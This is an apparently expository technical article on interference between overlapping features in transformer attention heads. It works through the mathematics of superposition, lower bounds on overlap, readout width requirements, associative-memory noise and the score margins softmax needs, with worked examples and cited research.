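# Interference between overlapping features in attention heads, and the limits it puts on retrieval

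## What does it mean for features to overlap in an attention head?

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Each head uses much shorter vectors than the rest of the model, commonly 64 or 128 numbers long rather than several hundred or several thousand.

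Interpretability researchers usually treat a vector inside a model as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this noun is plural" or "the previous word was Barack", that the model represents as a direction. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Once features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. In an attention head, interference can pull attention toward the wrong token or corrupt what the head copies from the right one.

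### One token through one head

Each token has a residual stream, a vector of width $d_{model}$ that runs through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It holds the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Every attention head reads from it and adds its result back.

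Suppose a text mentions "Barack Obama" early on, and the name "Barack" has just come up again. An induction head, a kind of head that continues repeated sequences, can now help to predict "Obama". Let $i$ be the position of the second "Barack" and $j$ any position up to and including it, with residual streams $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head computes:

1. **Query:** $q_i = W_Q x_i$. The learned matrix $W_Q$ turns $d_{model}$ numbers into $d_{head}$ numbers. Here the query amounts to "a token preceded by Barack".
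2. **Key:** $k_j = W_K x_j$, for every position $j$. The key of "Obama" contains "preceded by Barack", because a head in an earlier layer wrote that fact into its residual stream.
3. **Score:** $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$, a single number that is large when query and key point the same way.
4. **Softmax:** $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. This turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A lead of 3 in score becomes a twentyfold lead in weight.
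5. **Value:** $v_j = W_V x_j$, again $d_{head}$ numbers long. It holds what the head would copy from position $j$, here the identity of the token "Obama".
6. **Output:** $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The head averages the values by their weights, and $W_O$ expands the result back to $d_{model}$ numbers, which the head adds to $x_i$.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the last two steps in terms of features, with an induction head mapping a feature X to a feature "say X", which makes the model more likely to produce X next.

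Substituting the definitions into step 3 gives $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the head's query-key (QK) side, determine where it attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$, its value-output (OV) side, determine what arrives from an attended token. The products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ are both $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ matrices, but each can act on at most $d_{head}$ independent directions because its input has to pass through $d_{head}$ dimensions.

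Larger models have much wider residual streams than small ones, but their attention heads widen far less. Pythia-70m has a stream of width 512 and eight heads of width 64 per layer, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Qwen2.5-32B has a stream ten times as wide (5,120) but heads only twice as wide (forty heads of width 128), according to *Reviser* (2026). Head width is a design choice, though. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with heads of width 128, 256 and 512 on the same attention budget, and the models with the widest heads did best at retrieval from long contexts.

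New models also no longer rely on softmax heads alone for this work. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and found growing use of hybrids, which mix different attention and state-space layers. The high-performing open-weight models they compared still retrieve individual tokens.

### Five features in two dimensions

If feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ and a direction $w_a$ of length one, a vector that holds several features is $x = \sum_a f_a w_a$. The simplest way to read feature $a$ back is a dot product with its direction:

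$$w_a \cdot x = f_a + \sum_{b \neq a} f_b \,(w_a \cdot w_b).$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference, which is zero when all the feature directions are perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The load is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions they share.

The standard illustration comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated an existing hypothesis in a network whose true features were known. The network's input $x$ consists of five features, each a number that is zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses them into two dimensions, $h = Wx$, and the network is trained to reconstruct all five as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative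 numbers with zero and $b$ is a learned offset.

When the features are active all the time, training keeps the two most important ones, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is active only 5 percent of the time and all are equally important, the five directions form a regular pentagon. The load is then 2.5. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative products to zero, and a small negative offset removes the two products of 0.31. The offset also shrinks the true signal, so the network lengthens the directions to compensate.

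This arrangement works better when features are sparse, because most interference does harm only when features are active at the same time. If each feature in the pentagon is active 5 percent of the time, an active feature is the only one active about 81 percent of the time ($0.95^4$). In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a smaller case, with two on-off features pointing in opposite directions in one dimension. If each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, a ReLU reading fails only when both are active, and the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Dropping one feature and storing the other perfectly gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension gives a tenth of that error, and sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

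The toy model needs its ReLU for features to overlap with little interference. Shi and colleagues show that the best purely linear readout of the same two features explains half the variance of each, however rare they are. A standard attention head has no ReLU. Its only nonlinear step, softmax, acts on the scores and not the values, so the toy model's explanation for low interference doesn't necessarily carry over to attention. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy networks to real ones.

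### Where the overlap arises

A head meets overlapping features in the residual stream it reads, in its query-key space and in its value space.

Features are already crowded in the residual stream before an attention head reads from it. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Nobody has a full count of the features in a real language model. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* allowed for 16,384 features in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m's residual stream and 2,048 in the 64 dimensions of a head. Both work out to 32 features per dimension, but that ratio was a setting of the feature-extraction method, and the model's actual ratio may be quite different.

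The head's own projections then create further overlap, since two directions that are perpendicular in 5,120 dimensions need not stay so in 128. On the query-key side the trouble comes in pairs. Writing $f_a$ for the features at the attending token and $g_b$ for those at the attended one, the score before scaling is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, (W_Q w_a) \cdot (W_K w_b),$$

so every feature of one token can interact with every feature of the other. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, watched this happen in single trained heads. Each head had to find, among 16 items, the one that matched a query on two hidden variables. When the head was wide enough for all the components of both variables, each component interacted almost only with its own counterpart. When the components outnumbered the head's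 dimensions, components of one variable began to affect the score through components of the other. For heads of width 8, the 32-dimensional input had room for everything, so the bottleneck was the head. Overlap didn't always ruin the task. Accuracy was about 99 percent in most settings, and fell to around 85 percent for heads of width 8 when the hidden variables took continuous values.

The overlap can also be uneven. A head's query-key table splits into at most $d_{head}$ separate channels, its singular vectors, ordered by strength. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studied toy heads with up to twice as many feature pairs as dimensions. The extra pairs fell mainly on the weakest channel, and most of the other channels still served a single feature.

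A value vector $v_j$ holds the content the head should copy, along with traces of whatever else was present at that token. Wang (2026) points out in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that the weighted average in step 6 passes on the signal and the interference equally.

A head can avoid some interference by projecting out features. If $W_K w_b = 0$, feature $b$ never reaches the keys. The load inside a head therefore counts only the features that survive its projections, which may be far fewer than the stream contains. But if the unwanted features span all the dimensions of the stream, only the zero matrix maps them all to zero, so any nonzero projection lets some of them through.

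### Active features and stored relations

Activation interference comes from other features that are active in the vector being read, and it disappears when they are inactive. In the pentagon, if feature 1 and one of its neighbours are both active at strength 1, the dot product for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1. If the second active feature is one of the two distant features instead, the dot product drops to 0.19, and feature 1 is nearly cancelled out.

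Weight interference comes from the other relations stored in the same weight matrix, whether or not their features are active. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case in a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied out the matrices to get the direct effect of each input token on each possible next token. For the token "IN", which the model has to continue with "E" to complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct effect is to promote "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The error can appear when "IN" is the only active feature, because the token-to-token effects all pass through 256 dimensions and cannot all be set independently. Other paths through the model outweigh this effect, so the practical damage is small.

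That path bypasses the attention heads, but $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ are products of the same kind with a tighter bottleneck, 64 dimensions in this model. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, isolates the effect in a head with a construction where each token has its own input direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each vector therefore holds exactly one feature, and activation interference is impossible. When there are more tokens than key dimensions, wrong pairs still receive nonzero scores.

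The same arrangement of features can produce both kinds of interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats $W^\top W$, the table of overlaps between features in the 2022 toy model, as a set of connections. The intended table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the pentagon's overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 are unwanted connections. They are always present in the weights, where a researcher can see all of them at once, but they disturb a reading only on inputs that activate the features concerned.

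### When retrieval counts as reliable

A head can retrieve reliably despite considerable interference. Retrieval is reliable if, for every context in a stated class, the head puts most of its attention on the right token $j^*$ ($a_{ij^*} \geq 1 - \delta$) and returns that token's content with error at most $\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small chosen numbers. The first condition depends on the score margin, which is the gap between the pre-softmax scores of the right token and the highest-scoring wrong token.

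Requiring this "for every context" is demanding, because a head that finds the right name in ordinary prose may fail on a list of forty similar names if one of the wrong ones happens to score high. Adler applies a strict version of the requirement to the query-key side. Given a fixed list of which items should attend to which, the layer must recover the right partners in every context drawn from the vocabulary. Adler leaves the value-output side out of the analysis, reasoning that it cannot reliably repair misplaced attention. Adler measures a layer's resources by its total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the key width of each.

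### Several heads, and units with several meanings

Superposition inside one head means that features have to share that head's $d_{head}$ dimensions. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that several heads jointly carry out one unit of attention behaviour, while each head takes part in several units. Either could be true without the other. For example, a head might keep a few features in perpendicular directions and still supply only part of a behaviour that four other heads complete. Testing the attention superposition hypothesis in real language models therefore requires comparing heads, because the geometry inside a single head can't settle it.

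Polysemanticity is the observation that one unit, such as a neuron or a head, responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for it. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and describes other explanations. The features may be perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, the model may represent them nonlinearly, or it may have memorized its data without any meaningful features. According to the essay, superposition probably still causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice. Shi and colleagues give a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. If two features stored along perpendicular neuron axes are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

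This warning applies especially to attention heads. Rotating all of a head's value vectors and adjusting $W_O$ to undo the rotation doesn't change the head's output, so the individual coordinates of a value vector are arbitrary, and each will often respond to a mixture of things. A whole head can also be polysemantic without superposition. A head of width 128 has room for dozens of unrelated relations in perpendicular directions, so it could attend to matching brackets in one text and to surnames in another. To establish superposition, one has to show that the head reads more features than it has dimensions.

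## How large is the interference, and how does it grow?

The size of the interference depends on how much the feature directions overlap and on how many overlapping features contribute at once.

Random directions give a baseline for the overlap. If one unit vector lies along the first coordinate axis and a second is drawn at random, their dot product is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates sum to one and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. The overlap averages zero by symmetry and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. The typical size is 0.125 in 64 dimensions, 0.088 in 128 and 0.016 in 4,096.

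Some trained models stay fairly close to this baseline, while others depart from it. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the overlaps between token embeddings in dozens of open models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the limit of incidental similarity. This limit was below 0.1 in one group of models, mostly the wider ones, and above 0.2 in the other, where nearly all models use the same matrix for input and output tokens. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the limit would be 0.03. Guha treats embeddings as a stand-in for features in general, which is plausible but unproven.

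### The lowest possible overlap

When there are many more directions than dimensions, a careful arrangement of directions can't reduce interference much below that of a random one. The Welch bound makes this precise. Let the columns of $W$ be $N$ unit vectors, one for each direction, and let $G = W^\top W$ be the matrix of their overlaps.

1. The diagonal of $G$ holds $N$ ones, so its eigenvalues sum to $N$.
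2. $W$ has only $d$ rows, so at most $d$ of those eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ equal $N/d$, which gives $N^2/d$.
3. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $N(N-d)/d$ for the overlaps.
4. Dividing by the $N(N-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}.$$

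The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this bound. For 1,000 directions in 64 dimensions, that minimum is 0.121, slightly below the value of 0.125 for random directions. The pentagon from the toy model exactly meets the bound on the mean squared overlap, with a root-mean-square overlap of 0.61, but its distant pairs overlap by 0.81.

Features can meet the lower bound on interference even when a reader can't tell them apart. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two copies of the same set of perpendicular directions meet the bound, although every feature shares its direction with another. The paper also compares 40 released matrices with random ones of the same shape. Most of the released matrices were the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a model's activations into features. The random matrices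 were within 0.05 percent of the bound for the best linear readout, while the released ones had between 0.5 and 20 percent more squared interference. For one model, the comparison included dictionaries trained on a randomly initialized copy, and these were within 0.7 percent of the bound. The extra overlap therefore seems to come from what the model learned, though only one such pair of models was available.

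Even with a lower bound on the largest overlap, a huge number of directions can fit in $d$ dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use vectors whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ with random signs. The chance that two of them overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Among $N$ such vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $N^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this bound is at most one, there is a set of $N$ vectors in which no pair exceeds $\mu$, so $N$ can be as large as $e^{d\mu^2/4}$.

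In 4,096 dimensions with overlaps up to 0.2, this guarantees about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions. In 128 dimensions, the same overlap limit guarantees only three, which is useless because 128 perpendicular directions fit anyway. Allowing overlaps up to 0.5 raises the guarantee to about 3,000. These are lower bounds, so more directions may fit, but they show how much less room a head has than a wide stream.

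### From the stream into the head

If $W_K$ were a random matrix from 4,096 dimensions to 128, it would map two perpendicular directions in the stream to two unrelated random directions in the head, with a typical overlap of 0.088. The typical overlap between random directions in the stream would also rise, from 0.016 to about 0.09, a factor of roughly $\sqrt{4096/128} \approx 5.7$.

A learned projection can do better because it can discard features that the head doesn't need. If the head needs 100 features with linearly independent directions, $W_K$ can map them to 100 perpendicular directions, whatever the original angles between them, though other features may still pass through the projection. The estimate of 0.088 is therefore reasonable for features that the projection keeps without arranging them in any special way, but poor for a head that has specialized in a few features.

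Squared overlap falls as $1/d$, so doubling the width of a representation halves the squared interference. Shi and colleagues, who review work by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) on superposition and scaling laws, report that a geometric argument predicts a loss proportional to 1/width in one regime of a toy model. Fits to language models support the connection, but the mechanism is still unresolved. But if a developer widens the residual stream and keeps the attention heads at 128 dimensions, the baseline overlap inside each head stays at 0.088.

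### Reading one feature while k are active

Let a vector hold $k$ active features, each at strength 1, with random directions. (A $k$ without a subscript is a number here, while $k_j$ remains a key vector.) Reading an inactive feature $b$ gives

$$w_b \cdot x = \sum_{i \text{ active}} w_b \cdot w_i.$$

Each term has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The terms are independent, so their variances add to $k/d$ and the typical noise is $\sqrt{k/d}$. The reading for an active feature is 1 plus noise from the other $k-1$ active features. This noise is activation interference, and it affects attention scores directly, because when the query points along one feature's direction, its dot product with a key is exactly this reading.

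In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of the interference when feature directions have random Gaussian entries. For a given length of $x$, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal variables with the same spread, which increases with that length. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that normalizing $x$ doesn't reduce the interference relative to the signal, because it rescales both by the same factor.

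The simplest way to decide which features are present is to count every reading above one half. A normal variable with spread $\sqrt{k/d}$ exceeds one half with probability at most $e^{-d/8k}$. With $N$ candidate features, the expected number of false positives is therefore below $N e^{-d/8k}$, and it falls below one when

$$d > 8k \ln N.$$

Li and colleagues' general width formula reduces to the same expression for single features. Vompa proves a version with an explicit failure probability $\delta$, in which $d \geq 8k\ln(2N/\delta)$ is enough to keep every error below one half.

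For $k = 4$ and $N = 1{,}000$ the simple formula gives 221 dimensions. The normal approximation gives these expected counts per vector:

| Width $d$ | Typical noise | False positives (of 996) | Missed features (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 23 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |

At width 64, the threshold picks out about 27 features, only four of which are present. At width 256, it makes a mistake on roughly one vector in 30. Vompa's guarantee requires 339 dimensions for a failure rate of 5 percent, so it is somewhat conservative. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width, sparsity and number of features, and the normal approximation closely matched the observed failure rate once failures were rare.

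The number of dimensions required depends much less on the number of candidates than on the number of active features. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds 74 dimensions, while going from four active features to eight doubles the requirement from 221 to 442. A head can therefore handle many candidate features if only a few of each token's active features survive the projection.

Nearly all the errors in the table are false positives, because 996 features can produce them and only four can be missed. At width 128, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the false positives from 2.3 to 0.12 and increases the missed features to only 0.04. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the best threshold lowers the factor of 8 towards 2 when $\ln k$ is small compared with $\ln N$.

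Checking whether two features are both present takes more width than reading one. Li and colleagues consider all pairs of $N$ features at once, with a fixed threshold halfway between the "one present" and "both present" readings. When $\ln k$ is small compared with $\ln N$, getting every pair right with high probability takes about $8k \ln N$ dimensions, but driving the expected number of errors to zero takes $16k \ln N$. The second figure is larger because pairs share features, so one unusually bad reading spoils many pairs at once, and errors are rare but occur in large batches. With the best thresholds, the two requirements fall to $2k\ln N$ and $4k\ln N$.

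### Guarantees for every combination

These estimates describe a typical set of active features, but reliable retrieval has to work for every context in a stated class, and some sets can cause far more interference than a typical one. With 1,000 random directions in 256 dimensions, the four features that overlap most with a given feature together add about 0.7 to its readout. If those four are active and the given feature is not, its readout still exceeds a threshold of one half and it is wrongly detected, even though the average failure rate at this width is only about 3 percent.

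Garg and colleagues calculate the width needed to rule this out for a linear readout. They require every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value whenever at most $k$ features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1. Keeping every pairwise overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough, because the total interference from $k$ features then can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Random directions achieve this with a width of order $k^2 \log N$ for fixed $\varepsilon$, by the counting argument above.

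They also prove that any linear readout needs a width of order at least $(k^2/\log k)\log(N/k)$, so no other arrangement does much better. The table of responses between reading directions and feature directions has rank at most $d$. If $d$ is too small, any large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. By a result from graph theory, some feature must then have at least $2k$ such partners. At least $k$ of them shift its reading in the same direction, and activating those $k$ together breaks the guarantee.

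In the running example, the random construction needs about 1,770 dimensions to guarantee errors below one half for every input, more than the 1,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension. The worst-case guarantee therefore allows no superposition at this size, although 256 dimensions work for most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) finds a similar gap for identifying which features are active. Almost all sets of size up to order $d$ are recoverable, but recovery of all sets is guaranteed only up to order $\sqrt{d}$.

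A linear readout needn't use the feature's own direction, and an attention head has separate query and key matrices. Garg and colleagues show that the readout can work even when each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to its reading direction and all the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another. Only the overlap between each reading direction and the *other* features has to be small. The lower bound also covers this case, so using separate reading directions doesn't avoid the near-quadratic growth. Such large differences between feature and reading directions also require long vectors, because if the feature and reading vectors all have lengths close to one and the error is small, each reading direction must lie close to its feature.

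Nonlinear decoding needs much less width. A classical result in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order $k \log(N/k)$ is enough to recover every set of $k$ active features exactly. The decoder looks for the set of feature strengths that reproduces the vector with the smallest total absolute value. It can use its estimate of one feature to account for the interference that feature causes in another, which a fixed dot product can't do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative decoders, but a single query-key dot product still decodes linearly.

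No decoder can distinguish two sets of features that produce the same vector. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions are as spread out as possible, but if all three features are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, the same vector as when no features are active.

Learned dictionaries also do worse than random ones in the worst case. For each of its 40 matrices, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* calculated the number of active features at which at least one feature can no longer be read by any linear rule with a threshold. All 40 reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random matrices of the same shape. The calculation doesn't measure how often such combinations of features occur in real text.

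### What a threshold removes

A linear readout passes small errors on, while a threshold can remove them completely. With the same four active features among 1,000 in 256 dimensions, a linear readout along the feature directions gives each inactive feature a value of about 0.125 in size instead of zero. Over the 996 inactive features, the squared errors add up to 15.6. Setting every feature to zero would give a total squared error of only 4. A threshold at one half sets nearly all of the inactive features' values to exactly zero, leaving an expected squared error of about 0.03.

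*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that choosing better reading directions can't close this gap. The proof considers linear readouts that return each feature at full strength when it is active alone. Without this condition, a readout could reduce its error just by shrinking every answer. The rank argument behind the Welch bound gives a minimum average error for these readouts, which in the example is 11.6, almost three times the error from answering zero. More generally, when $k$ of $d^2$ features are active, with $k$ up to about $d/\ln d$, a threshold recovers a random active set exactly with very high probability, but every linear readout of this kind has a typical error per feature of order at least $\sqrt{k/d}$.

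The threshold works only while the total interference stays below it, so it doesn't help in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove that the near-quadratic requirement also holds for on-off features read with a threshold or a ReLU. Neither function ever decreases, so if an inactive feature can read higher than an active one before the function is applied, it can't read lower afterwards.

Thresholds also suit on-off features better than graded ones. A feature present at strength 0.3 would fall below a threshold of 0.5 and disappear along with the noise.

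### Reading one of N stored pairs

Activation interference grows with the number of active features, but weight interference grows with everything stored. Suppose a matrix stores $N$ pairs of keys and values, all of length one, as $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. Looking up key $k_j$ gives

$$M k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

*Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) uses this model for memories that write new facts into one shared matrix. The model also describes how a head's weight products can store many relations as a sum.

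For random keys, each overlap $k_i \cdot k_j$ has variance $1/d$. If the values point in independent random directions, their cross terms average to zero and the squared lengths of the unwanted contributions add. The noise vector then has a typical length of $\sqrt{N/d}$, the square root of the load, while the signal has length 1. With 64 pairs in 64 dimensions, the noise is as long as the signal. With 1,000 pairs, it is about four times as long in 64 dimensions and twice as long in 256. Case one gave only 0.25 and 0.125 at those widths because four features contributed instead of 999 pairs.

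A lookup can still succeed when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise is spread over many directions. If the values also have width $d$, the noise along any one wrong value has size about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The largest of $N$ such random contributions is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times that size, so the right value should score highest when $d^2$ exceeds roughly $2N\ln N$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the same threshold as a conjecture for large memories. For 1,000 pairs, the threshold is about 118 dimensions, although errors would still be common near it in a memory this small. Returning the value itself with little error requires far more dimensions, because $d$ must be much larger than $N$.

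Similar keys make the interference larger. Let the overlaps $k_i \cdot k_j$ have mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average square is $\rho^2 + \sigma^2$, so for independent values the noise has length

$$\sqrt{N(\rho^2+\sigma^2)}.$$

Random keys are the special case $\rho = 0$, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$. With 100 pairs in 128 dimensions, they give noise of 0.88. Raising the mean overlap $\rho$ to 0.3 while keeping the spread $\sigma$ the same increases the noise to 3.1. If the values also share a common component of length $a$, those components add up instead of partly cancelling, and they contribute about $N\rho a$, which is 15 for $\rho = 0.3$ and $a = 0.5$.

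Zahn and colleagues state that the interference grows as $N\rho$, but allow that a tighter analysis might give growth with $\sqrt{N}$. The derivation above supports $N\rho$ only when the values align. Their signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as $1/(N\rho^2)$, also fits square-root growth, because noise of size $N\rho$ would make it fall as $1/(N\rho)^2$. The difference matters for extrapolation, since going from 100 pairs to 10,000 multiplies the noise by 10 under square-root growth and by 100 under linear growth. Their experiments on memories with similar keys show severe failures, but don't determine which formula applies.

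Some of the damage from similar keys is also removable. If every pair of keys has nearly the same overlap $\rho$, the lookup returns

$$M k_j \approx (1-\rho)\,v_j + \rho\sum_i v_i,$$

plus noise of about $\sqrt{N}\sigma$. The second term is the same whichever key one looks up, so a fixed offset can cancel it. In the example with $\rho = 0.3$, this leaves a signal of 0.7 and noise of 0.88. The correction is less useful when keys form many separate clusters, since each cluster then needs its own offset.

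### When overlap helps

Active features in real text aren't independent of each other, unlike those considered so far, and the interference from a related feature can be useful evidence. Suppose two features always occur together, and both use the same direction with length $\sqrt{0.5}$. Each contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1. The two features share one dimension with no error and no threshold.

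Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this happens in networks trained on the word statistics of real text. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the set of words present in each Wikipedia passage, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions. "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

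If the data varies along no more independent directions than the network has dimensions, the best linear solution makes the interference exactly equal to the missing part of each signal. Real text only approximates this, so the networks also used a ReLU to suppress the remaining errors. Related words clustered most clearly when the compression was tight, at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They attribute this to the size of the weights, because sharing directions among related features takes much smaller weights than giving each feature a full-length direction and filtering out the noise.

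The random-direction formulas can therefore overestimate the harm on familiar text. But the benefit depends on the usual companions being present. In the two-feature example, if only one feature occurs, both read 0.5, and no threshold can separate the one that is present from the one that is absent. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where a reader has to recognize "Christmas" without help from "December".

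## Does softmax remove the interference?

Softmax can make interference harmless if the right token has the highest score by a wide enough margin. But softmax never changes the order of the scores, so when interference gives a wrong token the highest score, that token gets the most attention.

### Noise in the attention score

Reading one feature from a vector, as in the previous section, corresponds to a query that carries a single feature. Real queries and keys usually carry several. Suppose a query holds $s_q$ features and a key holds $s_k$, all at strength 1 and with directions $u_a$ and $w_b$ inside the head. The head has aligned one query feature with one key feature, so this pair contributes 1 to the score, and all the other directions are random. Then

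$$q \cdot k = 1 + \sum_{\text{other pairs}} u_a \cdot w_b.$$

The other $s_q s_k - 1$ pairs are uncorrelated and each has variance $1/d$, as before, so the typical noise is about $\sqrt{s_q s_k/d}$. Doubling the number of features in both the query and the key therefore doubles the noise.

With five features on each side and $d = 128$, the one wanted match contributes a signal of 1, and the 24 unwanted pairs add noise of about 0.43. A token without the match has 25 unwanted pairs, so its score averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.44. The right token outscores any given wrong token about 95 percent of the time. But a context of 1,000 tokens contains 999 wrong tokens. Their highest score averages 1.43, and about a dozen of them score above 1.

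The normal approximation gives these figures for a few other cases:

| Features in query and key | Width $d$ | Spread of wrong scores | Largest of 999 wrong scores | Right token ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64 | 0.63 | 2.03 | 6% |
| 5 and 5 | 128 | 0.44 | 1.43 | 17% |
| 5 and 5 | 512 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 89% |
| 1 and 5 | 128 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 97% |

Cutting the query to one feature helps more here than making the head four times as wide. The number of tokens has much less effect than either change. The largest of $\ell$ random scores is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln \ell}$ times their spread, so the right token should usually rank near the top once $d$ exceeds about $2 s_q s_k \ln \ell$. With five features in the query and five in each key, that threshold is about 345 dimensions at 1,000 tokens and 576 at 100,000.

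These estimates assume random directions. A trained head can do better by specializing in a few features (see the previous section). It does worse if the wrong tokens share most of their features with the right one, because the contributions from unwanted feature pairs then add up instead of partly cancelling. The actual noise can in principle be measured. Lee and colleagues point out that the score is linear in the query, so researchers who have identified a head's features can split each score into contributions from those features and see how much remains unexplained.

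The formula also leaves out normalization. Many transformers use Pre-Norm, which rescales each token's residual stream to a standard size before the head applies its matrices. As a result, features the head ignores can still affect its scores. If a token carries the wanted feature at strength 1 and unrelated perpendicular content of length 3, normalizing to length one leaves the wanted feature at 0.32. If the unrelated content has length 6, the wanted feature drops to 0.16, and the token's score falls by almost half. Softmax compares scores across tokens, and each token has its own rescaling factor, so this matters even though rescaling preserves the ratio of signal to noise within each vector. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that Pre-Norm avoids such interference only if the independent parts of the representation are mutually perpendicular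 and each has a constant length. The requirement is much easier to satisfy when normalization comes after the query, key and value projections.

### The margin that softmax needs

Let the right token's score exceed every other score by at least a margin $m$, in a context of $\ell$ tokens. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the right token's term leaves a 1 for that token and at most $e^{-m}$ for each of the others. Its weight is therefore at least

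$$\frac{1}{1 + (\ell-1)\,e^{-m}}.$$

Setting this to 0.9 gives $m = \ln(9(\ell-1))$. A head needs a margin of 9.1 to guarantee 90 percent attention among 1,000 tokens and 13.7 among 100,000. Each tenfold increase in context length adds about 2.3 to the required margin.

Scores of that size depend on long queries and keys. If both have length one, a perfect match in a head of width 128 scores only $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ after the standard scaling, and attention is almost uniform. A head can learn larger weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which multiply every score by a common factor, the sharpness $\beta$. A matched pair then scores $\beta$ instead of 1.

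In the last row of the table, the right token typically leads the best wrong one by 0.36, so a sharpness of about 25 gives the margin of 9.1. This sharpness is higher than usually needed, because the margin is large enough even if all 999 wrong tokens tie for second place. If the wrong tokens' scores are normally distributed, a sharpness of about 12 gives the right token 90 percent of the attention in a typical context.

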